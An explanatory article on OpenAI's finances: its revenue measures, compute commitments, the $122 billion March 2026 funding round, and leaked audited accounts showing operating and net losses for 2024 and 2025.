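# OpenAI's losses, its computing bill and the $122 billion funding round of March 2026

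## How OpenAI earns and spends money, and how both are measured

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, builds artificial-intelligence models and sells access to them, but it loses money. It runs the models mostly on chips and in data centres owned by other firms. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion to the company, valuing it at $852 billion. At the time it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, and the plan has since grown.

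How far $122 billion goes towards a bill of that size depends on OpenAI's revenue in the meantime and on how much of the bill it must pay unconditionally. OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders rely on announcements, leaks and other companies' filings. These sources often use similar names for quite different quantities.

### What OpenAI sells

*A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four ways OpenAI earns money: consumer subscriptions, products for companies, usage-based access for developers, and advertising. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of a word, when their software calls an OpenAI model through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs. Companies pay both subscriptions for their staff and usage charges.

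Usage-based sales can change quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, according to its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). After an 80% cut, customers have to buy five times as many tokens to produce the same revenue.

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. When OpenAI announced the March round, it reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so roughly one user in eighteen paid. OpenAI is trying to earn money from the rest through advertising. By the end of August 2026, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), relying on a source familiar with OpenAI's presentations to investors, reported that the company had told them to expect $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in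 2030. To reach the 2026 forecast, ads would have to average more than five times the August monthly rate over the last four months of the year.

### What it buys, and why so early

OpenAI's main cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need. Compute is used for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Training costs come before the model has earned anything and can be much larger than inference costs, which rise and fall with use. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, according to the prospectus for its share offering, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

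OpenAI rents computing capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google. Its chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and it has designed one of its own with Broadcom. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that the company would begin deploying that chip by the end of the year. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft also invested in the March round. When a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it, analysts call this circular financing. It makes both the investment and the sale harder to interpret, because neither is quite an independent sign of confidence.

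A large data centre cannot be built at short notice. It needs land, a power connection, a building and many chips, and its funders usually want a tenant on a long contract first. The industry measures a data centre's capacity in gigawatts (GW), the electrical power that the site can draw. Stargate, a building programme that OpenAI announced with SoftBank and others in January 2025, had a planned budget of $500 billion over four years for 10 GW. TechInformed reported that by September the partners had named enough sites for nearly 7 GW, with more than $400 billion of investment to come over the following three years. Most of the customers for this planned capacity have not yet placed an order.

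Friar acknowledged in July 2026 that infrastructure must be planned years ahead, while models and demand change much faster. Her answer, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), is to rent where possible, keep contracts flexible and release capital in stages as demand appears. OpenAI may well operate this way, but most of the contracts are not public, and an outsider cannot tell from her description how much of the bill OpenAI could avoid. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, thinks having too little computing power is both more likely and worse than having too much. It also gives a figure of almost $100 billion for backup capacity alone, to meet unforeseen demand.

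Anthropic's prospectus shows a mismatch between what the company has committed to spend on cloud services and what its customers have committed to buy. Anthropic had promised at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, much of it under take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. It reported about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligation, meaning sales under contract that it had yet to deliver, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. OpenAI has not published a comparable pair of figures.

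### An invented firm with $10 of sales

Suppose a small AI firm sells $10 of services in a year. On the first day, it signs a take-or-pay contract for $60 of computing capacity over five years, or $12 a year. The supplier also requires a $3 deposit, which will count towards the final year's bill. The firm uses $4 of the first year's capacity to serve customers and $8 to train its next model. It pays its staff $5, with $3 in cash and $2 in its own shares. Monthly sales grow through the year and reach $1.25 in December. Customers pay promptly, and the firm has no debt and pays no tax.

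| Measure at the end of year one | Amount | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 | sales over the twelve months |
| Annualised revenue | $15 | December's $1.25 × 12 |
| Gross margin | 60% | $10 less $4 of inference, as a share of $10 |
| Operating loss | $7 | $10 − $12 − $5 |
| Adjusted operating loss | $5 | the same, leaving out $2 of pay in shares |
| Cash burn | $8 | $10 − $12 − $3 − $3 |
| Commitment still to pay | $45 | $60 − $12 − $3 |

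All of these figures are correct, and a journalist could use any of them in a headline. The loss and the cash burn differ for two reasons. Pay in shares adds to the loss but not to the burn, because it is a cost that uses no cash. The deposit adds to the burn but is not yet a cost, because the firm has not received the capacity it pays for. The $45 is in neither figure because it belongs to future years.

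To honour a $60 contract, the firm needs to raise only what its customers don't cover. If sales stay at $10 a year, it will take in $40 over the next four years and pay out $57 (the remaining $45 of the contract plus $12 of cash wages). Investors will have to cover that $17 gap plus the $8 burned in the first year, or $25 in all. If sales jump to $20 a year and the same capacity can serve them, the firm will take in $80 against the same $57 and need nothing from investors beyond the first $8.

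### The measures applied to OpenAI

Revenue is what a company has earned from customers over a stated period. Annualised revenue, or the run rate, takes sales from a recent period and scales them up to a year. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that this period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell her which it uses. According to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. Because methods can differ, two companies' run rates are not strictly comparable.

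OpenAI is growing so fast that its run rate is far above its revenue. It took in around $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts revenue for the full year at $13.07 billion. Friar gave the annualised figure for 2025 as more than $20 billion. The three figures are consistent if sales climbed steeply towards December, but treating $20 billion as the year's revenue would overstate it by about half.

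The same thing happened in 2026. OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that pace, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The *Wall Street Journal*, as Forlini relays it, put the run rate at roughly $50 billion at the end of November and about the same two months earlier. The two reports need not conflict, because sales could have risen during the quarter. For example, hypothetical monthly sales of $2.5 billion, $3.3 billion and $4.2 billion from July to September would add up to $10 billion and give a run rate of about $50 billion by the end of September.

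Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service. It leaves out the cost of training, so an AI company can have a high gross margin and still lose a lot of money. OpenAI also uses an internal figure called compute margin, which counts only the cost of running models for paying users, according to Fortune (2025), citing The Information. Free users outnumber subscribers seventeen to one, so leaving out the cost of serving them makes the margin look better.

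Operating loss is the amount by which running costs exceed revenue. Adjusted operating loss leaves out some of those costs, which for OpenAI are mainly pay in shares. Net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments, which can be enormous in a year when a company rearranges its ownership. Cash burn is negative free cash flow, meaning the cash that operations and investment use up beyond what customers pay. OpenAI's latest forecast for 2026, which The Information obtained and Forlini repeats, is of a $45 billion cash burn, not a $45 billion loss.

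A compute commitment is a binding contract or a stated plan to buy computing capacity in future years. In late 2025 OpenAI's announced commitments came to as much as $1.4 trillion over eight years. Totals like this are maximums, and actual spending could be much lower.

Funding figures are ambiguous in the same way. Committed capital is the money investors have agreed to put in, whether or not they have paid it. They often pay in tranches, which are instalments due on a set date or when the company meets a condition. Post-money valuation is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. The Japanese investment group SoftBank gave a pre-money valuation of $730 billion for the 2026 round in *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), and adding the round's $122 billion gives a post-money valuation of $852 billion. No one has offered to buy all of OpenAI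 at that price. The new investors also bought preferred shares, which commonly carry rights that ordinary shares lack, so applying their price to every share probably overstates the company's value somewhat.

### How OpenAI raised money before 2026

In October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion. On 31 March 2025, OpenAI announced $40 billion of new funding at a post-money valuation of $300 billion (*New funding to build towards AGI*, 2025). Fortune (2025), citing the research firm PitchBook, called it the largest financing round of all time.

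Part of the $40 billion depended on OpenAI reorganising. OpenAI was then a for-profit company, OpenAI Global, controlled by a nonprofit founded in 2015, and the investors wanted a more conventional structure. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank and its partners would invest $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. If OpenAI had not changed how it shared out its profits by the end of the year (or early 2026, in certain circumstances), the December payment would shrink to $10 billion, reducing the total to $20 billion.

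In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a valuation of $500 billion, to buyers including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*). The sale is relevant here only because it put a price on the company, since the money went to the sellers and did not pay for computing. That month OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. This allowed its investors' claims to be converted into conventional shares.

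SoftBank then invested $22.5 billion on 26 December, on top of $7.5 billion in April, and other investors supplied $11 billion. The round closed at $41 billion, fully paid, and left SoftBank with about 11% of the company, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). There is therefore one precedent for OpenAI receiving a large conditional commitment in full, which took nine months.

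### What counts as evidence about a private company

Audited accounts are the best evidence about a company's past finances, because an independent accountant has tested them. OpenAI's have reached the public only through a leak, so readers depend on what reporters chose to print, which may not include the notes that explain an odd number.

Filings and notices from listed companies are nearly as reliable. SoftBank faces penalties if it misstates what it paid OpenAI and when, as does a supplier that misreports a contract. But each company discloses only its own side of the deal. SoftBank's notices give dates, amounts and percentages, but contain almost nothing about how OpenAI is doing. OpenAI plans to go public sometime in 2027, which would require it to file a prospectus like Anthropic's.

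Leaked results that OpenAI gave its investors are usually decent evidence of its sales, because the company has reason not to mislead people whose money it wants. But the figures are unaudited, and leaks often omit the definitions behind them. Leaked forecasts are much less reliable. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI told investors to expect $13 billion of sales that year, $22 billion of spending and a $9 billion loss. Sales came in almost exactly on target, but the loss was about $21 billion. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since nobody outside the company knows which costs the $22 billion left out, but anyone relying on the forecast would still have badly underestimated the loss.

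OpenAI's public statements are useful for specific facts, such as a date or a count of users, but the company chooses which numbers to publish and when, and it favours run rates over revenue. Outside analysts' models fill some of the gaps. The analysts state their assumptions, which is helpful, but any errors in the leaked figures they start from carry over into their estimates.

Market prices are the hardest measure to interpret. On 4 December 2026, after the report that OpenAI's sales had stalled, shares in CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%. Investors clearly think that OpenAI's business matters to CoreWeave. Nvidia's chief executive had been through a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so no one can say how much of the 8% fall was due to OpenAI.

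## What OpenAI says in public about users, sales and computing power

On 31 March 2026, the day it announced the $122 billion round, OpenAI also said its revenue was $2 billion a month, with more than 40% of it from enterprise customers (companies and other organisations). OpenAI used these figures, along with the 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers, to publicly support its valuation.

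The revenue figure is consistent with an estimate from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, which puts OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion. That averages $1.9 billion a month, and March would have been higher than the average because the company was growing. OpenAI also expected enterprise revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of 2026, and this happened early. Friar later described the split as about 50-50, according to The AI Corner's *OpenAI's $122B masterclass*, and Sacra put enterprise at more than half of revenue by August.

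OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it was earning $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the figure Friar had given in January, which was annualised revenue of $6 billion for 2024, or $1.5 billion a quarter. Perhaps OpenAI had passed $1 billion a quarter some months before the end of the year. Sales grew sixfold by March 2026 if measured from the lower figure, or fourfold from the higher one.

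These figures are probably true as worded, because OpenAI had just sold shares when it published them and misleading investors is illegal. But the announcement doesn't include costs, losses or the terms of any supplier contract. In it, OpenAI predicted that ChatGPT would soon become the fastest service to reach 1 billion weekly users, without mentioning that it had aimed to reach that number by the end of 2025. Hess (2026) reported the missed target in July, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. At the end of that month, OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

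Some of the figures measure activity but are little help in estimating revenue. For example, OpenAI said that developers' software was sending and receiving 15 billion tokens a minute through its API, or about 650 trillion a month, but did not give the average price. That volume would bring in about $650 million a month at an average of $1 per million tokens, or about $130 million at $0.20.

### Who pays, and how much

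March's revenue of $2 billion comes to $2.22 for each of the 900 million weekly users, but that average includes revenue from companies as well as consumers. If enterprise customers supplied at least $800 million, consumers supplied at most $1.2 billion, or $1.33 per weekly user. Advertising was earning only about $8 million a month, so nearly all the consumer revenue came from subscribers. That is at most $24 per subscriber for the month, which is plausible given that the standard plan cost $20.

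At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users. The new subscriber count includes business plans and the spring count did not, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* had listed more than 9 million paying business users separately. If they are added to the earlier count of 50 million consumers, subscriptions have grown by about 70% since the spring, rather than doubling.

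| Date | Weekly users | Paying users | Share who pay | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 500 million | 20 million | 4% | subscribers |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 50 million | 5.6% | consumers only |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 59 million | 6.6% | consumers and businesses |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million | 8.3% | consumers and businesses |

The figures for spring 2025 come from The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *ChatGPT reaches new growth milestones and runs into capacity issues*. The 2026 counts are minimums, because OpenAI gave each as "more than" a round number.

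The share of users who pay rose quickly, from 6.6% to 8.3% in nine months. In late 2025 OpenAI projected that 8.5% of weekly users would pay by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects to Have 220 Million Paid Subscribers by 2030*. If that projection used the same definition, the company has almost reached it four years early.

But some subscribers pay less than others. OpenAI expected much of the growth in 2026 to come from a cheaper plan with advertisements, as Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. If a service went from 50 million people paying $20 a month to 25 million paying $20 and 60 million paying $8, it would have 70% more subscribers, but its monthly subscription revenue would fall from $1 billion to $980 million. OpenAI has not published how many subscribers are on each plan. Its December count of "more than 100 million"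 also looks low beside the forecast of 122 million, which covered only consumers, unless the actual number was well above 100 million.

Revenue per user has still gone up. An annual run rate of $50 billion across 1.2 billion weekly users is about $3.47 per user a month, more than 50% higher than in March. Growing enterprise sales probably explain most of the increase. OpenAI's managers now seem to care less about the number of users. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told staff in December to put near-term revenue first. He called weekly users one of the proxy metrics that "require a second step to turn into revenue", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

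### Why free users are expensive

Most earlier internet services could afford to collect users first and look for revenue later. A social network or a video site stores its material once and sends out copies, each of which costs very little. ChatGPT generates each answer when someone asks for it, one token at a time, and each token takes a new round of calculation on an expensive chip. The cost of serving users therefore grows roughly in proportion to how many there are and how much each one asks.

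Sacra estimates that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025 and will spend $14.1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure works out to about $14 for each of OpenAI's roughly one billion weekly users. The average free user probably costs less, because the total includes heavy use by companies and programmers, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much less.

Friar said in early December that ads were earning $3 billion a year. She got this figure by scaling up one day's ad revenue from Cyber Monday, one of America's busiest online shopping days, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Even this flattering figure is only about $2.70 a year for each of the 1.1 billion people who don't pay. So free users may well still cost OpenAI more than they bring in, though some later subscribe or introduce ChatGPT at work, and OpenAI counts on both.

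Flat-fee subscribers pose a milder version of the problem. Huxiu notes that when someone on the $20 plan uses ChatGPT more, inference costs rise but sales don't. Heavier use raises revenue only when customers pay by the token, move to a more expensive plan or see more ads.

### The argument for buying more compute

OpenAI's justification for its computing bill, including the plan to spend $600 billion by 2030, is that compute pays for itself through a cycle it calls a flywheel. In the March announcement the company described it roughly like this:

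1. OpenAI uses more compute to train a more capable model.
2. Better chips and algorithms meanwhile lower the cost of producing each token.
3. The new model can do more complicated work, so people use it more and companies adopt it more widely.
4. The extra use brings in more revenue, and more revenue per unit of compute.
5. OpenAI spends the money on more compute, and the cycle starts again.

The main evidence for this is three years of figures that Friar published in January 2026, showing OpenAI's compute in gigawatts and its annualised revenue. The last two columns below are calculated from her figures.

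| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per GW | Extra revenue per extra GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | $10.5 billion | $10.8 billion |

The fit is very close, partly because the figures are rounded. A published figure of 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which would put 2023 revenue per gigawatt between $8 billion and $13 billion. Friar also did not say whether the gigawatts are a year-end total or an average over the year. If they are an average, it would be fairer to compare them with the revenue OpenAI actually earned over the year, which in 2025 was $13.07 billion, or $6.9 billion per gigawatt.

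Taken at face value, Friar's series supports part of the argument, because OpenAI sold more as it obtained more compute. But according to step 4, each gigawatt should earn more as the cycle repeats, and revenue per gigawatt barely changed in three years. OpenAI may have used a growing share of its capacity for research, which would hide a rise in revenue per gigawatt from the rest, but the series does not separate the two uses.

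Three pairs of numbers also can't establish that compute drives sales. OpenAI may have rented more capacity because it saw sales rising. Or enthusiastic investors may have driven both by paying for data centres and for the free service that attracted customers. Either explanation fits the table, and in the flywheel itself, sales also drive compute. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would want monthly figures showing whether sales jumped soon after new capacity opened and whether OpenAI had been turning customers away beforehand.

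### Is demand greater than supply?

Friar says OpenAI did have customers it could not serve. She wrote in January that more compute in those years would have brought faster adoption and more revenue. If she is right, it is fairly clear that added compute led to added revenue, because a company with unmet demand sells as much as it can supply. In June she said on a podcast that there were not enough tokens available and that OpenAI would still be short of compute throughout 2026, according to Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*. One of the hosts, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, gave a rule of thumb that a gigawatt is worth about $10 billion a year in revenue to OpenAI. Friar did not dispute this, but the figure matches her own series, so it adds little independent evidence.

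Some evidence from before 2026 supports her claim. The Decoder reported that Altman was already worried about capacity when ChatGPT passed 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. However, a shortage of compute is partly due to a lack of money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research and training as well as inference. OpenAI could have had more by outbidding others for it. Whether that would have been profitable depends on what the extra customers would have spent.

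The claim looks weaker for late 2026. Friar had conceded in January that capacity sometimes runs ahead of use. In July OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80%. A seller with more orders than it can fill would not normally do this, although lower costs or pressure from rivals could explain the cut. Sales then stalled in the autumn, and insiders attributed this to customers not raising their spending rather than to a lack of chips, as Landymore (2026) relays in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

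A shortage of computing power probably limited OpenAI's sales in 2025 and perhaps for part of 2026, but by November the limit was probably customer demand.

Rivals also complicate the third step of the cycle, because a better model attracts more use only if customers prefer it to the alternatives. In the week to 3 December, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch easily between companies' models. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had taken 23.9% at the same point after its release in September, according to Huxiu. OpenRouter's customers are unusually quick to switch, so these figures overstate the drop across OpenAI's whole business. OpenAI had spent heavily on compute between the two releases, but Anthropic and Google had also improved their models.

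The last step, in which revenue pays for the next round of compute, has not happened yet. In 2025 OpenAI spent $8.4 billion of its $13.07 billion in revenue on inference. The remaining $4.7 billion did not cover training, wages and other expenses, and the company lost about $21 billion, which investors funded.

### What the next gigawatt might earn

OpenAI announced on 29 April 2026, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW of computing capacity in the United States by 2029. This capacity is under contract, but much of it does not exist yet. OpenAI contracted 3 GW of it in the 90 days before the announcement, including 2 GW from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Over the same period, plans to expand a Stargate site in Texas fell through, and OpenAI paused a project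 in Britain and dropped one in Norway.

Ten gigawatts is about five times what OpenAI had in 2025. At $10 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, that capacity would have to bring in $100 billion a year, twice the run rate of November 2026. Each gigawatt could earn more if OpenAI gets better at using it. Brockman argued in his December memo that greater efficiency frees compute for work that earns revenue, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*. Each could also earn less, because the keenest customers have mostly signed up already, newer subscribers are choosing cheaper plans, and competitors are pushing prices down.

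Steady sales of $10 billion a year per gigawatt would not by themselves make the spending profitable. Stargate's original budget of $500 billion for 10 GW implies a construction cost of $50 billion per gigawatt. Sales would take five years to match that, even before the cost of electricity and staff, and the chips may need replacing by then. OpenAI rents the capacity, so it does not pay this up front, but the owners need to recover it through the rent. Neither Friar's post nor the March announcement gives the rent per gigawatt, so an outsider cannot work out whether adding a gigawatt would reduce or increase the company's losses.

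## The audited accounts for 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's announcements leave out what it spends. The fullest record of its costs comes from its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, which someone leaked to Ed Zitron, a journalist and harsh critic of the AI industry. Zitron published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), eleven weeks after the March funding round. The *Financial Times* verified the figures with people familiar with the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026).

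Neither outlet published the documents themselves. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgement for that reason and expected the final versions to appear when OpenAI sells shares to the public. But the revenue figure matches the $13.1 billion that The Information had reported before the March round. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* also points out that Zitron had earlier accused OpenAI of greatly inflating its sales. The figure weakens that accusation, so he is unlikely to have chosen it to suit his argument.

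| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5× |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8× |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5× |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2× |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7× |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 2.7× |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4× |

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of delivering the service, which for OpenAI is mostly inference. Research and development includes researchers' pay and the cost of training models.

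### Three different losses for 2025

News reports gave OpenAI's 2025 loss as $21 billion, $38.5 billion or $60 billion. All three figures come from the same accounts, and the table below shows how they are related. The $2.12 billion gain is calculated from the other lines.

| 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Rise in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants | + 41.55 |
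| Interest and other items (net gain) | − 2.12 |
| **Net loss** | **60.35** |
| Share of the loss falling on noncontrolling members' capital | − 17.87 |
| Share falling on redeemable noncontrolling interests | − 3.95 |
| **Net loss attributed to OpenAI** | **38.53** |

The $41.55 billion charge reflects a rise in the value of investors' rights to OpenAI shares, and has almost nothing to do with running ChatGPT. Before the reorganisation of October 2025, OpenAI's investors held convertible interests, which could later become shares. American accounting rules treated these interests as OpenAI's debt and required the company to revalue the debt as its valuation rose. Suppose an investor pays $10 for a right to a tenth of a firm worth $100. If the firm's value rises to $300, the right is worth $30, and the firm has to record a $20 loss even though it has paid out no money. The same applies to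 some warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price.

The charge was very large because OpenAI's valuation more than tripled in the year to October 2025. In effect, OpenAI reported a large loss because investors had become more optimistic about it. The charge should not recur, because the investors now hold conventional shares. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, puts the charge at roughly $30 billion rather than $41.55 billion. The newspaper may have counted only the part that fell on OpenAI itself, but neither outlet explains the difference.

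The last lines of the table deduct $21.8 billion of losses. This is a standard step in the accounts of a corporate group, though Zitron found a similar deduction of $3.74 billion in the 2024 accounts unclear. When outsiders own part of a subsidiary, accountants divide its loss between them and the parent company. The deduction doesn't reduce the group's costs, and the remaining $38.53 billion is OpenAI's share of the loss.

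That portion is a poor basis for comparison because it depends on who owned which part of the group, and the ownership changed during the year. The eightfold increase reported in headlines was the rise in that portion from $5.09 billion in 2024 to $38.53 billion in 2025. The operating loss rose 2.4-fold. It is the better guide to the business because it is unaffected by the revaluation and the split between owners. It includes pay in shares, as it should, since staff would otherwise want cash.

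### What a dollar of revenue cost

OpenAI spent $3.37 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025.

| Cost per dollar of revenue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $0.72 | $0.57 |
| Research and development | $2.11 | $1.47 |
| Sales and marketing | $0.30 | $0.44 |
| General and administrative | $0.25 | $0.12 |

Gross margin rose from 28% to 43%. Research is still the largest cost by far, but it grew more slowly than revenue. Spending on sales and marketing grew fivefold, faster than revenue.

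OpenAI spent less per dollar of revenue in 2025 than in 2024, but it lost more money. Revenue grew by $9.4 billion and costs by $21.5 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $2.30 of extra spending. This lowered the average from its 2024 level of $3.37, but growth would reduce the loss only if the extra spending fell below $1 per extra dollar of revenue.

### What Microsoft charged

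OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft came to $17.2 billion in 2025, or half of everything it spent. Zitron gives the amount under each heading.

| Heading | Charged by Microsoft | Share of OpenAI's spending under that heading |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $10.59 billion | 55% |
| Cost of revenue | $6.05 billion | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $0.04 billion | 3% |

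Most of this must have been for compute, since Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud supplier. But Microsoft also takes 20% of what OpenAI earns from ChatGPT and its API, according to *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, an earlier article in Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. Neither company has confirmed the rate. If the $17.2 billion includes a revenue share of about $2.6 billion, Microsoft charged about $14.6 billion for compute, or 43% of OpenAI's total costs. Payments to other suppliers, such as CoreWeave, would raise compute's share of total costs by an unknown amount.

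Estimates made before the leak give a similar share. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at about $8.8 billion for inference and $8.3 billion for research. The total, $17.1 billion, is again about half of all spending. The research figure now looks low, because Microsoft alone charged $10.59 billion for research. Half is therefore a reasonable estimate of compute's share, though the true share is more likely to be higher than lower.

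SoftBank also paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, and Microsoft paid it $303 million. Zitron does not report what the payments were for. If they were all revenue, these two investors supplied 9% of OpenAI's sales. Microsoft's payment may be OpenAI's cut from Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that sells OpenAI's models directly to businesses. Zitron's newsletter gives a 20% rate for this cut too, which would imply about $1.5 billion in Azure sales of those models. SoftBank also invested $30 billion in OpenAI that year, which makes its payment a modest case of circular financing.

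### Does OpenAI lose money on its users?

For years Zitron argued that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. He said on a podcast in November 2025 that inference alone cost OpenAI "two or three times" its revenue. If that were true, growth would only make OpenAI run out of money faster. Enough growth could eventually cover training and its other costs if customers pay more than they cost to serve.

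Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* argues that the leaked accounts Zitron published disprove his own claim, because gross margin was positive in both years and rising. This is clearly right on the specific claim. Twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $26 billion, but Microsoft's entire charge for training, inference and everything else was $17.2 billion.

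But a positive gross margin doesn't show that serving users is profitable unless cost of revenue includes the cost of serving free users. A company can reasonably treat a free service as advertising and record its cost under marketing. Sevilla and colleagues, drawing on reports in The Information, estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025 and about $4 billion for free ones. They suspected that OpenAI recorded the cost of free users under sales and marketing, because a leaked marketing figure for early 2025 was far too large to fit an earlier report of $300 million for all of 2024. The audited figure for 2024 is $1.11 billion, so the earlier report left something out, but the figure doesn't show whether that was the cost of free users.

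OpenAI's margin for 2025 varies a great deal with what counts as a cost of serving users.

| Costs counted | Amount | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Audited cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | 43% |
| Inference for all users | about $8.8 billion | 33% |
| Audited cost of revenue plus $4 billion for free users | $11.5 billion | 12% |
| Audited cost of revenue plus all sales and marketing | $13.2 billion | −1% |

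The 66% is close to OpenAI's internal compute margin. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* reports that this margin, which counts only paying users, had reached about 70% by October 2025. The 33% is the gross margin that The Information reported for the year, and Sevilla and colleagues derived their $8.8 billion from it.

The audited figure falls in between, and OpenAI could plausibly have reached it in two ways. It may have included the cost of most free users, which would add about $3 billion to the $4.5 billion for paying users. Or it may have included none of that cost, and Microsoft's $2.6 billion revenue share and smaller items such as payment fees made up the difference. In that case, the margin would be about 12% with free users included.

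The Microsoft charge recorded as marketing was $527 million. It should have been in the billions if OpenAI had recorded $4 billion of free use as marketing and Microsoft's data centres had handled most of it. Either other suppliers ran most of the free service, which seems unlikely for 2025, or OpenAI recorded most of the cost under other headings.

Some inference spending may be recorded as research and development. The Decoder reported that Zitron had earlier obtained Azure figures that put OpenAI's inference at $8.67 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft's charges for the full year under the three headings other than research totaled only $6.6 billion. If the Azure figures are accurate, OpenAI recorded at least $2 billion of inference as research and development. This could be proper, because researchers also run models to test them or generate training data, and a cloud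 supplier might bill that as inference. The amount could also include the cost of serving some free users.

OpenAI very probably earned more from paying customers than it spent serving them, and it probably covered the cost of inference for free users as well. Even if the entire sales and marketing budget had been spent on free users, OpenAI would have roughly broken even before research and administration costs.

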